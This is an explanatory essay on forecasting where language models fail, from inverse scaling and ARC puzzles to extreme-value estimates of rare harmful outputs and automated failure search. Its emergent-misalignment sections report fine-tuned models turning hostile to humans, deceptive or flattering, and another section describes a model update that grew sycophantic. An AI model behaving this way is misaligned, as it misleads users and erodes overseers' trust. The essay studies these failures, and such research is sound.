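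They strongly suspect people would do better, but didn't test any. Their results do show that the 2023 success was much narrower than it looked. However, they point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never said a network couldn't behave systematically. The 1988 argument was that a theory of networks can't explain why every human mind that can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. No test score can refute that argument, so it can't be used to forecast how a network will perform.

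Other people drew from it the forecast that networks would stumble over new arrangements of familiar words. This was true of the networks of 2018 but not of current language models, which have no trouble with Ann, Bill and Claire. A narrower version still looks sound, which is that a network may apply a rule well within its training range and fail just outside it, as transformers do on many of the length tests based on C-RASP.

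### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger networks usually imitate their training text better, so they should do worse than smaller ones on tasks where that text is a poor guide to the right answer. In 2022, Ian McKenzie and other researchers offered prizes for tasks with this pattern, which they called inverse scaling.

In one winning task, models had to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they had learned the saying better. McCoy and colleagues later found the same bias towards probable answers in cipher tasks. In other winning tasks, models had to follow an instruction that changed the usual meaning of a symbol, or answer a question containing "not".

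Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the prize tasks on larger models. On most of the tasks, accuracy fell with size at first and then rose again. Wei's team suggested that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. A small model can do neither. A medium-sized model has learned the easier task, such as completing the saying, and so gets the question wrong. A large enough model can also follow the instruction.

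The predicted pull toward the saying was real, but the trend did not continue. Predicting the reversal would have required knowing how quickly a model learns the saying and how quickly it learns to obey an instruction that conflicts with it. The design indicates that both abilities should improve with size, but not at what size one overtakes the other.

### Puzzles that memory should not solve

Some sceptics argued that language models recombine what they have memorised and so can't solve puzzles of a kind they have never seen. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had created a test in 2019 that is suited to checking this claim. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve these puzzles without special knowledge. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared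 in 2025.

In May 2025, leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95%. This is the company's own figure, but even a much lower score would refute the claim that such models can't solve these puzzles at all.

Sceptics have two replies. The first is that the puzzles are no longer new. Developers know the format and can train on many similar puzzles, so a high score may reflect practice with this kind of grid. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker defence of the original forecast, because the sceptics had said practice would not solve the test.

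The other reply is that the successful systems are of a different kind. Reasoning models try out many ideas before they answer, while the sceptics were talking about models that answer straight away. Chollet can make this reply more convincingly than people who said only that a text predictor could never do it, because he had named a change that would make the failure go away. In 2024, before reasoning models were available, he said that progress would require combining neural networks with a search for programs that fit the examples.

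### A failure that experts did not expect

The four forecasts above predicted failures that did not occur or did not last. Forecasts can also miss failures that do occur. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, the broad change in behaviour that Betley and colleagues saw in GPT-4o models they had trained to write insecure code.

The researchers found emergent misalignment by accident. According to *on emergent misalignment*, an online commentary, they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores. The researchers then checked whether those scores were accurate.

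Before publishing, Betley and his co-authors asked other researchers, who did not know the results, to rate how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental outcomes that included the real ones. The commentary quotes Owain Evans, one of the co-authors, as saying that the respondents found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes the survey as pre-registered and says the experts failed to predict the result.

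This is unusually good evidence of what experts thought beforehand, although a rating of surprise is less precise than a probability. It also helps in assessing the claims of the many people who said afterwards that they had expected the result. One commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it. But according to the commentary, he had forecast that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which doesn't specify what the model would do.

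The result is easy to explain in hindsight. People who deliberately write harmful code may also write other harmful things, so a model trained on their text could learn to associate the two. But the same training could plausibly have made the model worse at everything, or only more likely to suggest hacking. One person quoted in the commentary had expected roughly that.

Researchers still disagree about what needs explaining. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated prompts. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on odd but harmless preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. Those rates are close to the 4% another study found after training on insecure code, so training data need not be malicious to have this effect.

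Such rates are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. Small details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial finding that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost immediately, which turned out to be largely an effect of the length of the answers in the training data.

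### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the model before its narrow training. They averaged the model's internal vectors for the harmful training prompts, then measured how far each test prompt's vector was from that average. After training, prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

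The format of the training examples also mattered. Bad medical advice caused much more misalignment when it was written as ordinary questions and answers than when the researchers rewrote it as code. Across the datasets tested in both formats, using code reduced the rate of misalignment by about half. The question-and-answer format may have had a larger effect because the test prompts were also ordinary questions.

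The correlation is less impressive as a forecast. Li and colleagues report it for the network layer where it was strongest, which they could identify only after seeing the results, though many other layers showed the same trend. They also kept only test prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. Finally, the distance predicts which prompts will be affected most if the training does harm, but a developer first needs to know whether it will do harm at all.

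In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, before and after training. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour.

The researchers measured how often the forecasts gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, although emergent misalignment had been public knowledge for more than a year. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

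A more elaborate method scored 0.80. An AI system inspected the dataset and rated how deliberately the data pushed towards the misbehaviour in question and how broadly towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had increased in other training runs and how common it already was in the model. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, using datasets left out of the fitting.

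This is evidence that a forecaster can learn something from the data before training, but the gain is moderate. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always forecasting a 22% chance would give an average squared error of about 0.17, and the method reduced this to 0.134. The researchers also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the models trained on the remaining data usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

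### What separates these predictions from those that held

Most of the predictions that failed were claims that a kind of system could not do something, while most of those that held were claims that one task would be harder than another. LeCun and the puzzle sceptics reasoned from how a model produces its next token, and did not account for what it could do by producing thousands of tokens before answering. Minsky and Papert's readers made a similar mistake when they applied a proof about networks with one layer of adjustable weights to networks with more than one.

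As McCoy and colleagues predicted, o1 still did better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text than when it was an improbable one, although reasoning training had made it much better at both. Such an improvement can disprove a claim that a system is unable to do a task, even if the system still finds that task harder than others.

The better forecasts also came with a way to test the proposed cause of the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed ordinary next-word training for their models' failure to find a route, and the failure disappeared when they reversed the order of the answer. Someone could have tested LeCun's argument similarly in 2023 by inserting an error into a model's answer and counting how often the model corrected it. If his forecast was right, the model would almost never have done so.

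With emergent misalignment, the experts knew the training data and method, but not which behaviours training had linked in the network. They had no mistaken formula to correct, so this failure calls for a different remedy. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reading the data can partly make up for the missing knowledge, once someone has trained enough other models to learn which features matter.

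## Does knowing the design beat extrapolating from past performance?

Chen and colleagues made their best forecasts of misbehaviour by combining a reading of the training data with the results of other training runs. A forecaster can also ignore the design and use only past results. A model that has usually answered a certain kind of question correctly will probably answer the next one correctly too, whatever the reason.

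An average score is a poor predictor of whether a system will solve a particular problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but a new problem may be very easy or very hard. Forecasters therefore need a way to tell which past problems resemble the new one.

### Comparing a question's demands with a model's abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her seeing might rate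 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description and three examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation of 0.86).

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and find the level at which the model is right half the time. The largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail well above level 5. Adding hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but hardly change its measured ability. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model's ability is 2, a forecaster can predict failure and name the missing ability. These measurements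 don't show whether the weakness comes from the data, the architecture or the rewards.

For numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor combines many decision trees and uses only the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with two other kinds that learn from the wording of the question. One averages standard word vectors, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict whether the model being tested would answer correctly.

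Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model answered correctly above one it answered incorrectly. Ranking at random would score 0.5.

| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text, with a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

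A predictor of errors is also a learned system, so distribution shift affects it in the same way. The word-vector predictor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics or phrases went with errors in its training questions. The demand ratings held up better because a hard logical step can occur in any subject.

The ratings' advantage over the trained Llama model was much smaller for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o and the Llama model scored 0.74, but for o1 the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail. The shortage would get worse with newer models unless the researchers added harder questions.

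Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the same method is about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's ranking score on familiar tasks, not the share of forecasts that were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

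A test with a thousand requests will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. If a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is about 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A model that refuses a request once may still have a small probability of complying. The researchers measure that probability for each request, either by sampling many answers or by taking the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

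Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually high or low values. It shows that the upper ends of many different distributions take one of only three forms, and the researchers assume one of these. If they are right, plotting ln(−ln Q) against ln n gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it.

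Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the requests are ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answer, but 100,000 requests should include about one that produces a harmful answer at least a tenth of the time.

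Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation on generated requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A few forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten, though most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

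Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key word for the substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand. The method also assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers change their requests when they learn what works. For example, a sample of KataGo's ordinary games would have given little warning of the ring attacks that beat it.

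*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar forecast that extrapolates less far. The researchers measured the risk of 30% of a set of 7,725 requests and used the results to estimate the highest risk among the rest. The estimates were reliable, but the set consisted of 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways, so the unmeasured requests may have closely resembled the measured ones.

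### Searching for groups of failures

Someone who doesn't know what to test can let software look for failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary benchmark questions and has GPT-5.2 write new ones, either by moving to a different subject or by slightly changing an earlier question. GPT-5.2 can use web search and Python to check the correct answer. The search returns most often to questions whose variations have produced many errors, but it also tries some that it has hardly explored.

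The software then groups the errors. A language model describes what was wrong with each answer, and the software turns the question and this description into a vector, so it can group errors by kind as well as by subject. A language model then summarises each group from typical and borderline failures, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs are especially useful to a forecaster because they show where the failure stops.

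Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced errors. The search favours questions that cause trouble, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search found 11 groups of failures, while errors on the existing benchmarks formed two. But for the five models with published figures, the grouping method classed 32 to 51% of the failures as noise. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, so some of its mistakes could count as failures of the tested model, although Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found its verdicts reliable.

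Catalogues of failures often group them under headings like "counting errors" or "invented facts". These headings name symptoms, and one symptom may have several causes. Models miscount letters, words and objects in pictures for different reasons, so a user can't tell from the heading "counting errors" whether a model can count the cars in a photograph. A different tokeniser might help with letters but would do nothing for cars. An entry can support a prediction only if it states when the failure occurs and what probably causes it. Engineers get closer to this with failure mode and effects analysis, because they start from a part and its function.

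### New tasks, new models and secret training

The methods differ in what they can forecast and in what a forecaster needs to know:

| Method | New tasks | New models | Rare events | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability profile | Fairly good | Only after testing | Poor | Answers to thousands of rated questions |
| Predictor trained on wording | Poor if very different | Only after testing | Poor | Answers to thousands of questions |
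| Extrapolation from the riskiest requests | Not designed for this | Only after testing | Good if requests stay similar | Many answers per request, or the model's probabilities |
| Automatic search | Can find failures | Only after testing | Can find them, but not their frequency | Access to the model and checkable answers |
| Argument from design | Good if the argument covers the task | Possible before training | Can suggest the kind, but not the frequency | The training task, data, architecture and rewards |

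Knowing a system's design is most useful before there is a model to test. Even the standard forecasts of benchmark scores use one fact about the design, the amount of training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, in which scores on several popular benchmarks rose predictably with the amount of training.

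Other facts about the design improve such forecasts. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the architecture and data mix of 92 open models and predicted their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these facts to model size and the amount of training text improved the predictions by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Models balanced language and programming tasks best when code made up about 15 to 25% of their training text. These are correlations between designs and average scores, so they can't show which questions a model will get wrong.

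Few developers release their full training text, even for open models. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the makeup of each model's training text by having the model write thousands of passages from an empty prompt and sorting them by type. Where the training text was known, its share of web-like text correlated strongly with the share in these passages (0.92). The study covered only pretrained models. After post-training, a model may no longer write much like its pretraining text, and the passages would not show what its developers rewarded.

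Outsiders seldom know the training data or rewards of closed models. They usually know that a model was first trained to predict the next word and is probably a transformer. That is enough for broad predictions, such as that the model will favour probable answers, but outsiders can only use public text to estimate how often a task appears in the training data. An outsider who did not know that OpenAI's April 2025 update was trained with a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings could not have used that reward to predict the update's flattery, but could still have measured the flattery once the model was available.

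Secrecy about training data also weakens the other methods. If a model has trained on the test questions, its record will make it look more capable than it is. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this by rating how unusual each question is, but a rating can't show whether a particular question was in the training text.

No study appears to have compared predictions from a system's design with predictions from its past results on the same individual questions. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, which predicts scores on whole benchmarks. They collected the scores of 72 models on 29 tasks, with 44% of the scores missing, and filled the gaps much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. Predictions from past scores alone were right about a model's exact rank on a task 45% of the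 time, and within two places 84% of the time. Adding facts such as the model's size and the type of task made the predictions more accurate. This supports using both kinds of information, but benchmark scores can't show whether either would have revealed a particular blind spot.

### Letting the design choose the test

If a company uses a language model to copy customers' surnames from emails into a database, the model may change a rare name into a common one, such as Johnsen into Johnson. The training task gives us reason to expect this problem, because it can lead a model to favour probable text, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. On some of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 was much more accurate when the correct answer was probable than when it was improbable. Copying a name is much easier than those tasks, so the gap could be close to zero.

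The company takes 400 emails and makes two versions of each, one with a common surname and one with a rare surname. Suppose the model copies 98% of the common surnames correctly and 93% of the rare ones. The gap is 5 points, give or take about 3. If 10% of customers have rare surnames, the company can expect about 250 errors in 10,000 emails, 70 of them in the 1,000 emails with rare surnames.

A random sample of 400 emails would have contained only about 40 rare names and three errors on them, too few to reveal the pattern. Reasoning from the design made the measurement more efficient because it showed which comparison to make.

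The company can also check the explanation by asking the model to sort the same emails into orders and complaints. The surname isn't part of that answer, so accuracy should hardly change between the two versions. If it also falls by 5 points, the model has trouble reading emails with rare names, and a preference for probable answers is not the main cause. Using a program instead of the model to copy the name from the email should remove the errors, provided the program finds the right words.
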